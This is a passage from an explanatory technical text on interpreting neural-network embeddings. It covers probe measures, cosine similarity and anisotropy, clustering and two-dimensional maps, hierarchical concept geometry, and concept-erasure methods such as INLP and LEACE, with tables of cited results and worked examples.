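To check the measures, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two factors at random from a square, converted them into 256 random cosine waves, and fed these into a network with 1,024 numbers in its last layer. They compared an untrained network with two trained to output the factors through a linear readout, one with a penalty on large weights. For the transfer test, they trained the probe on points near the centre of the square and tested it on points further out.

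| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration | Forward R² further out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with a penalty | 1.00 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Trained without a penalty | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.80 | close to 1 | 0.996 |
| Untrained | about 1 | about 0.2 | about 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Forward R², the ordinary probe's share of explained variance, is the same for all three networks. The untrained network reaches this level with only about 100 numbers per vector. Reverse R² differs clearly between the networks and shows the effect of the penalty. Reading a factor from a direction with little variance takes large weights, so penalising large weights pushes the factors into the directions with the most variance. In the penalised network, two components hold 99.6% of the variance and the points lie on a plane. In the untrained network, the points lie on a curved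 surface, and the probe ignores the variation due to the curvature.

Comparing reverse R² with its ceiling can also mislead. In the simulation, the untrained network reaches about 0.2 out of a possible 0.25, or 80%, because its first two components hold so little variance. By that ratio alone, it would seem well organised by the two factors. Its spectral concentration is also fairly high, at 0.71, though it was far lower in narrower networks. These figures support Kutluozen and colleagues' advice to report the ratio beside the raw value. Some of the untrained network's structure presumably comes from its input, since the two factors already account for about 25% of the variance of the cosine waves.

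### Results on image models

The main experiment uses computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals, each of which can move in two directions, giving 12 positions to predict. Kutluozen and colleagues drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, an underwater world and a western one. They tested DINOv3-B/16, an image model from Meta that represents each picture with 768 numbers, against an untrained copy:

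| Measure | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forward R², same penalty for both | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Forward R², penalty chosen by cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse R² | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Share of the ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation with true positions in the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

A linear probe recovers the positions well, but they account for only 18% of the variance, less than a third of what 12 properties could account for. The positions therefore do not organise this space in the strict sense, even though researchers often say that a model represents a property when a probe scores this well.

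Training still made a large difference. The positions account for about nine times as large a share of the variance in the trained model as in the untrained copy, a much greater contrast than between their forward scores. The choice of penalty explains part of the original forward gap, because the untrained vectors have far less variance and the same penalty restricts them more. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubled the untrained model's forward R² but hardly affected reverse R².

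The transfer results are harder to assess. When the probe used an average over image patches instead of a single summary vector, the trained DINOv3's correlation with the true positions fell from 0.91 within a style to 0.65 across styles, and the untrained model's fell from 0.51 to 0.23. The trained model's drop halves the explained variance, so a good part of what the probe uses depends on style. The gap between the models stayed at about 0.4, which Kutluozen and colleagues treat as the strongest sign that DINOv3 represents position in a way that doesn't depend on style. But the test doesn't separate some other models from their untrained copies. For CLIP, the cross-style correlations were 0.34 trained and 0.31 untrained, and an untrained ResNet-50 did better than the trained one.

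Training raised reverse R² in all six image transformers, by 0.15 to 0.24. In the DINOv3 family, the large model had a higher forward R² than the small one (0.91 against 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 against 0.26). Positions can therefore be easier to read in a larger model while accounting for a smaller share of its variance, presumably because it represents more of everything else. On celebrity photographs labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, trained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and untrained ones 7% to 11%.

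On some simpler pictures, however, training lowered reverse R². On dSprites, which shows single white shapes on a black background, DINOv3's reverse R² fell from 0.61 to 0.09 with training, although its forward R² rose from 0.16 to 0.42. On 3D Shapes, which shows one object in a plain room, reverse R² fell from 0.67 to 0.11 and the forward scores were equal. The vectors from these untrained networks vary along only a few directions, and in such plain pictures the position, size and colour of one object account for much of the variation. The factors explain 84% of the variance of the raw pixels on 3D Shapes, compared with 17% in the scenes with people and animals. A network that only passes on its input can therefore have a high reverse R², so the measure needs the same untrained baseline as an ordinary probe.

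The result also depends on how the researcher encodes the properties as numbers. A cyclic property, such as an angle or a hue, can enter the regression as a sine and cosine or as a single number from 0 to 1. For DINOv3 on 3D Shapes, the trained model's reverse R² was 0.56 lower than its untrained copy's with the sine and cosine, but 0.08 higher with the single number. The difference changed sign in two of the six combinations of transformer and dataset.

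### Using the measures on text

All these results come from vision models and a simulation. Kutluozen and colleagues leave language models to future work, but note that the measures apply unchanged once someone has specified the set of properties. That is much harder to do for text. When a program draws the images, there is a complete list of the properties it varied, but nobody has such a list for 4,000 passages from books. A low reverse R² may therefore mean only that the list left out the properties that organise the space.

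For the running example, a researcher could label each passage for fiction, dialogue, tense, period and length, fit the regression on some books and calculate reverse R² on others. They could then compare the result with those from the untrained copy of the model and the random divisions of books. Because fiction and dialogue are related, a regression on fiction alone also captures variance due to dialogue. A fairer measure of fiction's contribution is how much reverse R² drops when fiction is removed from the full list of properties, although that drop is zero if the two labels always coincide.

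Rare properties have a low reverse R² almost by definition. If a property shifts the embedding by a distance D and holds for a share p of the passages, it contributes a variance of p(1 − p)D². A property of half the passages contributes 0.25D², while a property of 1% of them contributes 0.0099D², about 25 times less. A mention of poisoning might therefore shift a passage's embedding as far as being fiction does and still have a very low reverse R². For rare properties, transfer to new kinds of text is the most informative of the three measures.

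## Reading distances, angles, clusters and two-dimensional maps

A linear probe can be 100% accurate on embeddings in which every point's nearest neighbour belongs to the other class. Suppose ten fiction passages are at (0, 1), (0, 2), …, (0, 10) and ten non-fiction passages are at (0.5, 1), (0.5, 2), …, (0.5, 10). The line x₁ = 0.25 separates the classes, but each passage is 0.5 from the nearest passage of the other class and 1 from the nearest of its own. A search for the nearest passage to any of the fiction passages would therefore return non-fiction.

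This can happen because an unpenalised probe can undo any reversible linear transformation of the space, just as it can undo a rescaling. If M is an invertible matrix, then

w·x = (M⁻ᵀw)·(Mx)

so a probe on the transformed embeddings Mx can give every passage the same score as before. Multiplying the first coordinate by 20 puts the two columns 10 apart, and every passage is then closer to all of its own class than to any passage of the other. Distances have changed completely but the probe's accuracy hasn't, so it can't tell us which of the two spaces we have.

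*Estimating class separability of text embeddings with persistent homology* (Gourgoulias, Ghalyan and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar pair of columns to show that separable classes can form one connected cloud. One of its measures, the Thornton index, is the share of nearest neighbours that have the same label, and it is a good check to run beside a probe. If we count one neighbour per passage, the index in the example is 0% before the stretch and 100% after it. The neighbours should come from other books, as with a grouped split.

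Zhou and Srikumar report that the distance between the regions that whole classes occupy correlates with how well classifiers perform. In the example, this distance grows from 0.5 to 10. Computing it requires labels, and it is weak evidence of whether two particular texts are alike.

### Cosine similarity

The usual measure of similarity between two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

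cos(x, y) = x·y / (|x| |y|)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) showed that for some models this number is arbitrary. Its example is a recommender system that gives each user a vector u and each film a vector b, and predicts the user's interest in the film from u·b.

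With a user at (3, 2) and films at (1, 1) and (1, −1), the predictions are 5 and 1, and the cosine between the films is 0. Dividing the second number of every film by 10 and multiplying the second number of every user by 10 moves the user to (3, 20) and the films to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). The predictions are still 5 and 1, but the cosine between the films is now 0.98. Rescaling the first number instead gives a cosine of −0.98.

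If the training objective depends only on the predictions, nothing in training favours one of these solutions over the others. If there are as many dimensions as films, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different films zero. A second common objective penalises large user vectors and large film vectors separately, which fixes the scale and makes the cosines unique. Steck and colleagues leave open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity.

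*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the argument but attributes the arbitrariness to how the vectors are trained. Bouhsine claims that keeping the vectors at length 1 during training removes it, whereas scaling them to length 1 afterwards does not. The proof has a gap. If the two films are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), multiplying their first numbers by 1.22 and their second by 0.71 keeps both lengths at 1 but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. With many films in varied directions, no such rescaling keeps every length at 1, so the conclusion should hold for real data.

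Cosine similarity has a clearer meaning in text-embedding models trained using it than in the hidden states of ordinary language models. Multiplying a language model's last-layer hidden states by any invertible matrix, and undoing this in the output layer, leaves all next-word probabilities unchanged.

*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) tested whether vectors that are close together also do equally well on probing tasks. Each sentence was represented in three ways: by the average of its token vectors, by the vector of the special start token in BERT-style models, and by the vector of one random token. In Electra, a relative of BERT, the start token's vector was almost perpendicular to the average, but they did about equally well on most of the 216 probing tasks. The random token's vector was very close to the average but did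 much worse on tasks about grammar and meaning. In RoBERTa, all three vectors were close together but performed very differently.

A constant offset could explain the Electra result. If every start-token vector contains the same large component, its cosine with the average will be low whatever else the two share, but a linear probe can cancel the offset with its constant b. Subtracting the mean of each kind of embedding before taking cosines would test this. The study compares different vectors for the same sentence, so it is only indirect evidence about whether two different sentences with a high cosine are alike. It does show that closeness is not a sound basis for choosing between kinds of embedding.

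### Narrow cones and outlier dimensions

Two words can have a cosine above 0.95 even if they are unrelated. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, found that the hidden states of randomly chosen words in GPT-2 had an average cosine of about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, and of almost 1 at the last layer. The vectors lie in a narrow cone instead of spreading out in all directions, a property called anisotropy. Ethayarajh corrects for this by subtracting the average cosine for random pairs at the same layer, and any report of cosines should at least state that average.

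Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the cone to a few dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they measured each dimension's contribution. At two layers of XLNet, another language model of that period, one of the 768 dimensions supplied 99% or more of the average cosine. In the last layer, one dimension averaged 180, while the others averaged about 0 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that dimension were exactly 180 for every word, it would contribute 32,400 to each vector's squared length and the other 767 together would contribute about 460, so two unrelated words would have a cosine of about 0.99.

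These outlier dimensions also vary a lot, so they affect which words are closest much more than a constant dimension would. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from XLNet's last layer, the cosines over the remaining 767 explained only 2.8% of the variance in the original cosines. After they removed three from GPT-2's last layer, the cosines over the rest explained 23%. The outlier dimensions' values were strongly correlated with a token's position and with punctuation, so words with a high cosine similarity were often just words in similar positions.

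Standardising each dimension brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. Standardising is also a good check, because a conclusion that disappears afterwards probably depended on a few coordinates. But it is still a rescaling, so it does not recover the true distances.

More recent text-embedding models are uneven as well, and how uneven depends on the prompt. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, embedded 10,000 texts from Wikipedia with prompts meant for different tasks. They calculated IsoScore, which is 1 if the variance is spread evenly over all directions and near 0 if a few directions hold most of it. They also estimated the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which a point's neighbours differ from it. For gte-Qwen2, a model with 3,584 numbers per text, the results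 were:

| Prompt for | IsoScore | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 0.006 | 11 |
| Classification | 0.005 | 22 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.078 | 38 |

The geometry of a model's embeddings for the same texts changes with the prompt, so a researcher has to measure the space under the prompt used for the probe. IsoScore uses variances, which ignore the mean, so it doesn't measure whether the embeddings lie in a narrow cone. An evenly spread cloud far from the origin would have an IsoScore near 1 and an average cosine similarity near 1.

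Unevenness is not a defect in itself. Using only two of the 3,584 numbers in its embeddings, gte-Qwen2 scored 76.3 on classification. E5-large, a smaller model that is far more even by IsoScore, scored 75.7 using all 1,024 of its numbers. Retrieval needed more numbers, because ranking by similarity uses every direction, while a probe can rely on one or two good ones. Cutting gte-Qwen2 to 512 numbers lowered its retrieval score by about 1.5 points.

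### Clusters

In the example of two columns, k-means with two clusters would put the top five pairs in one cluster and the bottom five in the other. The adjusted Rand index between these clusters and the classes would be −0.06. This index is 1 when two groupings are identical and averages 0 for random groupings.

Something close to this happened with Urdu verbs. In "vo ghar gayā" ("he went home"), *gayā* means "went". In "bacca so gayā" ("the child fell asleep") it follows the verb for "sleep" and adds only a sense of completion, which makes it a light verb. Adeeba and Butt (2026), in *Contextual Embedding Evidence for Main-Light Verb Distinctions in Urdu*, collected 1,126 sentences with seven such verbs and took each verb's hidden state from the last layer of three models. For each verb, they trained a linear probe to separate main from light uses, and separately ran k-means with two clusters.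 The averages over the seven verbs were:

| Model | Probe F1 | k-means agreement (adjusted Rand) | Cosine distance between the class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| UrduBERT | 0.997 | 0.778 | 0.177 |
| DunbaaBERT | 0.986 | 0.017 | 0.034 |
| Multilingual BERT | 0.952 | 0.141 | 0.045 |

On DunbaaBERT, the probe for *baiṭhā* ("sat") made no errors, while k-means did slightly worse than chance. The two main groups in that space must differ in something else, which k-means does not identify. The last column is hard to compare between models without knowing how far apart unrelated words are in each. DunbaaBERT separates the uses better than multilingual BERT by another measure, the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own class with its distance to the other.

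The probes may have scored high just by detecting the part of speech of the word before the verb. That was enough to separate the two classes, because a sentence counted as a main use if a noun came just before the verb and as a light use if another verb stem did.

Poor agreement between clusters and labels is not evidence against linear decodability. Good agreement, as in UrduBERT, is evidence that the label accounts for much of the variation, unless the clusters match some other label even better. A researcher should compare the clusters with every available label, such as length, source and verb tense, and repeat the comparison with different numbers of clusters.

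### Two-dimensional maps

Papers often show embeddings as a coloured scatter plot. Three methods produce most of these plots, and each keeps something different:

| Method | What it keeps | What it distorts |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | The two directions with the most variance | Points that look close may be far apart in the other directions |
| t-SNE | Which points are near neighbours | The size and density of groups, and the distances between them |
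| UMAP | Near neighbours, taken from a graph that links each point to its closest ones | Much the same as t-SNE; the overall layout depends heavily on the settings and starting positions |

PCA is the easiest to interpret because it is a plain projection. A projection can only shorten distances, so groups that are apart on the map are also apart in the space, but groups that overlap on the map may be apart in the space too. If 768 dimensions had equal variance, the map would show 2/768 of the total variance, or 0.26%, and a property that a probe predicts perfectly could be invisible on it.

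The t-SNE method turns distances into probabilities. For each pair of points, p is high if they are neighbours in the original space and q is high if they are neighbours on the map. The method then moves the points on the map to minimise

Σ p ln(p / q)

Drawing true neighbours far apart incurs a large penalty, since a pair with p = 0.1 and q = 0.001 adds 0.46 to the sum. Drawing distant points close together incurs almost no direct penalty, since a pair with p = 0.001 and q = 0.1 adds −0.005. The map is therefore fairly reliable about which points are neighbours and unreliable about any larger structure. The method also adjusts its scale at every point so that each has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. As a result, tight and loose groups appear at similar sizes, and with a low perplexity even random noise can break up into clumps.

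In the two-column example, a map that keeps near neighbours together will mix the colours of the two classes, even though a probe separates them perfectly. A map with cleanly separated colours can also mislead. A t-SNE map of the 4,000 passages would probably show about 40 islands, one per book. Each island would be a single colour if the passages were coloured by fiction, but also if they were coloured by the random-books label. The first check I'd want to see is the same map recoloured with a few random divisions of the books, which takes a minute. I'd then want to see the map redrawn with other random seeds and settings, and any visible grouping confirmed by a measurement in the full space. Adeeba and Butt follow the last check, using PCA plots only as illustrations.

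### Concepts as right angles and polytopes

Some researchers make the much stronger claim that concepts form regular geometric shapes. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the output vectors of Gemma and LLaMA-3. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying that token's output vector with the model's last hidden state. Because a model's predictions don't determine the angles between these vectors, Park and colleagues first had to choose how to measure them. They whitened the vectors, which means transforming them so that they vary equally in every direction.

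They then defined a vector ℓ for each concept, such as "animal", which ideally has the same dot product with every animal word and a dot product of zero with all others. If moving along this vector makes animals more likely without favouring mammals over birds, it follows that

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal) = 0

The vector for "mammal" is the vector for "animal" plus a vector at right angles to it that represents what distinguishes mammals from other animals. The members of a category form the corners of a polytope, so mammal, bird and fish form a triangle. Park and colleagues report that more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, fit this pattern.

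*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports the same right angles and polytopes in two cases where they should not reflect meaning: categories of unrelated words ("toaster", "penguin", "jelly") and animal categories in a matrix of random, untrained output vectors. This is partly because random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In n dimensions, their cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is about 0.02 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Polytopes are even easier to get, since any three points not on one line form a triangle.

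A toy example shows how right angles arise from bookkeeping alone. Suppose whitening has made the vectors for the letters a to f perpendicular, each of length 1. Call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a on its own a "lant". With each concept's vector as the average of its letters,

ℓ_blegg · ℓ_lant = 1/3 and ℓ_blegg · ℓ_blegg = 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3

so ℓ_blegg · (ℓ_lant − ℓ_blegg) = 0, exactly as the theory predicts for a real hierarchy. (The critique adds the letters instead of averaging them, which gives −2, but its point survives the correction.) The result needs only that every lant is also a blegg.

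Park replied that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and described new ones. Pairing each concept with a random parent gave nonzero cosines, which Park took to show that high dimension alone doesn't produce the right angles. That is true, but the nesting of the categories could still produce them. In the toy example, the cosine is also nonzero (−0.5) if we give "lant" the wrong parent, made of d, e and f. A second baseline shuffled the vectors among the words but kept the nesting, and the right angles appeared. The third test is the convincing one. Park estimated the parent and child vectors from separate parts of the data, which disrupts the nesting. The right angles then disappeared with the shuffled vectors but remained with the real ones.

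The exchange also shows that a two-dimensional map can mislead. The critics had plotted sadness and joy as perpendicular, which seemed absurd for opposites. Park pointed out that the plot's axes were sadness and emotion in general, so it gave no information about a vector for joy. With that vector estimated from the critics' own word lists, the cosine between sadness and the difference between sadness and joy was 0.68, whereas a right angle would give 0.

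The polytope findings have held up less well. Park's defence is that the theory predicts more than corners: the words of each category should also cluster tightly at them, though in practice they are somewhat dispersed. A reader of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, drew random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got polytopes, but smaller ones than for animals. It is therefore worth reporting a polytope's size and how tightly words cluster at its corners, compared with shuffled categories, but not its mere existence.

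If the right angles in a hierarchy are real, they still need an explanation. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive them from how often words appear near each other. They assume, and confirm on average, that words closer together in WordNet's hierarchy co-occur more. Take four words, flower, tree, bird and fish, and suppose that each has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its sibling and 0.25 with the two words on the other branch. The main patterns in this table of similarities, with their strengths, are:

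- all four words together: 1 + 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 2
- plants against animals: 1 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.25 = 1
- flower against tree, and bird against fish: 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 each

The broadest division comes first, followed by the finer ones. Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for larger trees and find it in word2vec and in Gemma's output vectors, much more strongly than in shuffled baselines. Vectors built only from a fitted curve of co-occurrence against distance also reproduced the near-right angles between parent and child. Nava and Wyart conclude that usefulness to the model does not drive this geometry, but that goes slightly beyond their result, which shows that co-occurrence is enough to produce it. The geometry alone is therefore not evidence that the model has a mechanism for handling hierarchies.

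### Equal use, unequal variance

Distances, angles, clusters and two-dimensional maps all give most weight to whatever moves the embeddings furthest, which may not be what most affects the model's behaviour. Lampinen and colleagues, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), trained networks to report several features of their inputs and varied how complex each feature was, how common it was and when the network learned it. Features that were simple, common or learned early took up much more of the representation, although these properties made little difference to the part each feature played in the network's behaviour.

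The order of learning explains only part of this gap. In the follow-up *Representation biases* (2025), training a network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Another suggested cause is that a network can represent a complex feature in several non-equivalent ways, whereas the natural ways of representing a simple feature differ only by a linear transformation.

Suppose an easy feature moves the embedding to 5 or −5 along one axis, and a hard feature moves it to 0.5 or −0.5 along another. A later layer with weights of 0.2 and 2 receives 1 or −1 from each, so both matter equally to the output, and a probe can classify both perfectly. But the easy feature accounts for 99% of the variance. It determines which texts are neighbours, k-means with two clusters separates the texts by this feature alone, and it produces the only visible division on a PCA map with equal scales.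 The hard feature would have a reverse predictivity of 1%. If the easy feature is a text's length and the hard one its irony, a researcher who relied on distances and maps would wrongly conclude that length affects the model's output far more than irony does.

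## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A model can encode a property that its training task gave it no reason to use. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. They then trained probes to use the networks' sentence vectors to tell past-tense sentences from present-tense ones. The probe was 82.2% accurate for a network that sums word vectors, compared with 82.4% for the same network trained on equally many ordinary pairs. For a recurrent network, the figures were 82.8% and 82.9%.

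Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, accuracy for the summing network fell to about 61%, whether or not tense had varied in training. But a network can also learn information its task doesn't require. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network on an artificial task, deciding whether two strings of letters begin with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

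### Removing one direction

The usual test of whether a model uses a property has four steps:

1. Fit a linear probe at one layer and scale its weights to length 1. Call the result w.
2. Run the model on new text, and at that layer replace each hidden state h with h' = h − (h·w)w.
3. Let the remaining layers run, and measure the change in the model's accuracy or next-word probabilities.
4. Repeat with random directions for comparison.

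With w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (3, 1), h·w is 2.6 and h' is (1.44, −1.08). Every edited state has a product of zero with w, so the original probe can no longer distinguish between them. If the states have a large average component along w, the edit also shifts them all. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) avoids this shift by removing only each state's deviation from the mean μ along w, which gives h' = h − ((h − μ)·w)w.

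Researchers often take a large drop in accuracy as evidence that the model uses the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, tested the assumption behind both conclusions by training a new probe on the edited states. The models were small and had exact tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, or whether a string of bits has so far contained an odd or even number of ones (its parity). For a transformer on the nesting task, the original and new probes both had an accuracy of 1.000. For Mamba, a recurrent model, their accuracies on parity were 0.987 and 0.988, respectively. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's.

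Suppose, for example, that a hidden state stores a yes-or-no property y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe uses only the first copy. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one can still read y from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy collapses if its later layers use the first coordinate and stays the same if they use the second.

A drop of zero is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the property, because the model may be using another copy. Jiang argues that a large drop is just as uninformative about whether the model needs the property. Jiang is right, but a model that fails without the first coordinate was using something in it, though this could be y or other information along the same direction.

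With two perfect copies, a penalised probe would weight both equally, and removing its direction would erase both. A little noise can prevent this. Suppose y is 1 or −1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1 in the first copy and 0.2 in the second. The best probe then gives the cleaner copy more weight, in proportion (4, 1). Removing that direction moves the class means from (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (−0.18, 0.71) and (0.18, −0.71), and a new probe is still 99.99% accurate. This happens because the direction that best predicts a property generally differs from the direction between the class means.

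### Removing direction after direction

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) repeats the removal. The researcher fits a probe, projects out its direction, fits a new probe to what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than guessing. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to remove linguistic properties from BERT's last layer and measured how well the model could still predict words. The words were visible in the input, so accuracy started at about 94%:

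| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed, out of 768 | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

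Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could detect the start of a phrase far more accurately than the 59% achieved by always guessing the same answer, yet removing this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties they tested, there was no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance to those predictions, although six is too few to rule one out. When BERT filled in masked words, removing part-of-speech information made it predict content words in place of some function words, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

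The random directions control for the damage that any removal of that size would do. In a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Word accuracy recovered fully for parts of speech, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, evidently because removing 738 of 768 directions had also destroyed much other information.

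### Erasing a property in one step

INLP removes so many directions because it follows the probe's weights. *LEACE* (2023) proves that making the class means equal is enough to prevent any linear probe from achieving a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. The converse also holds. The first result follows from Jensen's inequality, which implies that a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If the means are equal, the probe can do no better than if every example were at that shared mean, where it would make the same guess for all of them.

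The method, least-squares concept erasure, makes the means equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the embeddings. It rescales the space so that all directions have equal variance, projects out the directions that correlate with the label, and undoes the rescaling. For two classes, this simplifies to

x' = x − [a·(x − μ) / (a·Δ)] Δ, where a = Σ⁻¹Δ

Δ is the difference between the class means, μ is the overall mean, Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings, and a is the direction of a least-squares probe. The formula measures the property along a but subtracts along Δ. In the noisy example, a is proportional to (4, 1) and Δ is (2, 2). The formula subtracts half of Δ from the class mean (1, 1), which moves it to (0, 0). The other class mean also moves to (0, 0). For 18 parts of speech in BERT, the method removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360.

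Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with both methods. Word accuracy was 94.1% before removal and fell to:

| Property removed | INLP | As many random directions | LEACE | As many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
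| Part of speech (45 classes) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so the drops in those cases are not evidence that the model uses the property. With LEACE, removing the property always did more damage than removing random directions, but the effects were much smaller. Removing 12 parts of speech caused a loss of 32 points in the original study and 4 points with LEACE. A simpler method based on class means caused a loss of 7 points, so the size of the effect still depends on how the researcher removes the property.

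Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer has a larger effect. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, it raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left the loss at 0.69. An older erasure method that ignores correlations between features raised the loss to 3.24, and *LEACE* attributes the difference between the two methods to the older one damaging other information.

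### The corrected result

Jiang also used INLP to remove a whole subspace instead of a single direction, and compared the resulting loss of above-chance accuracy with the loss from removing random subspaces of the same size. On parity and a task of combining permutations, removing one direction had reduced the small models' above-chance accuracy by at most 5%. Removing the whole subspace reduced it by 78% to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, while removing random subspaces reduced it by at most 4%. For two pretrained models fine-tuned on parity, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, the reductions were 71% and 89%, against 2.4% and 1.3% for random subspaces.

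These tasks are a good check on the method because the property is the answer the model has to give. A model that solves parity must represent parity before its output layer, so the earlier finding of almost no loss there was misleading. For the same reason, the results don't show how often models use decodable properties that aren't the answer.

The two figures for pretrained models are also uncertain. Their standard deviations over four training runs were 0.35 and 0.19, and the erasure was incomplete. Even when up to 256 of the 768 directions could be removed, new probes averaged 54% accuracy on Pythia and 64% on Mamba, compared with 50% for guessing. Jiang therefore calls the losses lower bounds on the loss from complete erasure. But that assumes the removed directions held nothing else the model needed, and comparison with random subspaces can't establish this. The comparison is much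 weaker on the nesting task, where removing a random subspace of the same size already produced a loss of 0.42 for Pythia.

### The most readable layer and the most damaging one

The layer with the best probe is often not the layer where removal does most damage. On the nesting task, counting layers from zero, Jiang found:

| Model | Layer with the best probe | Layer where removing one direction costs most | Accuracy lost there |
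|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 7 | 30 points |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 19 | 46 points |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 9 | 21 points |

The losses vary by about 20 points between training runs. They also come from removing single directions, so they show where the model is sensitive to the probe's direction, not where it depends on the property. In BERT the order is reversed, since erasing parts of speech with LEACE did the most damage at layer 11, later than the layers where linear probes for parts of speech do best.

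Removing a property from an early layer may have little effect because later layers can rebuild it from the surrounding words. Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time and trained new probes on the layers after it. Removing it from one of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' scores by only 6 to 13 points, while removing it from a layer in the second part of the network lowered them by 17 to 46 points. The model may therefore rely heavily on a property in later layers even if removing it from an early layer has little effect.

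### Traces that survive

Even a linear score can carry information about the class when the class means are equal. In the earlier example, where food and countries shared one axis, texts with and without a country had the same average, yet a threshold could still classify three of the four groups correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that equal means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5.

A model can also use traces of a property that no linear probe detects. In one of the small Mamba models, after INLP removed 23 directions, a new linear probe for parity was 51.4% accurate, but the model still solved the task. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes non-linear methods as erasing more than linear ones but mostly lacking the guarantees that linear methods have. It proposes a non-linear method with guarantees under stated conditions. How much other information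 is lost during erasure also varies by model. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports removing a sensitive attribute from DeepSeek's embeddings of biographies with only a mild loss in accuracy on the main task.

### Other properties that disappear too

Correlated properties cause the opposite error. In the earlier example of fiction and dialogue, fiction with dialogue lay at (1, 2), passages with neither lay at (−1, −2), and the fiction probe had weights (1, 2). Removing the probe's direction moves both groups to (0, 0). A model that used only whether a passage contained dialogue would then fail, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it used whether the passage was fiction.

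Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. A maximum-margin probe will also use a correlated feature if that feature separates the examples closest to the boundary. They then trained classifiers to detect contradictions between sentences, using data in which the presence of negation words such as "never" did not vary, so using negation would not have helped the classifiers predict the labels. When negation correlated with contradiction in the data used for removal, INLP still eventually reduced their accuracy to chance.

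LEACE has this problem too. If fiction passages contain more dialogue, equalising the class means for fiction also removes the difference in dialogue. Returning the correct fiction labels to the model doesn't reveal the mistake, because the labels also supply information about dialogue. The researcher needs to fit the erasure on passages in which fiction and dialogue are uncorrelated. Kumar and colleagues also recommend applying the removal to a classifier known not to use the property, whose accuracy should stay the same.

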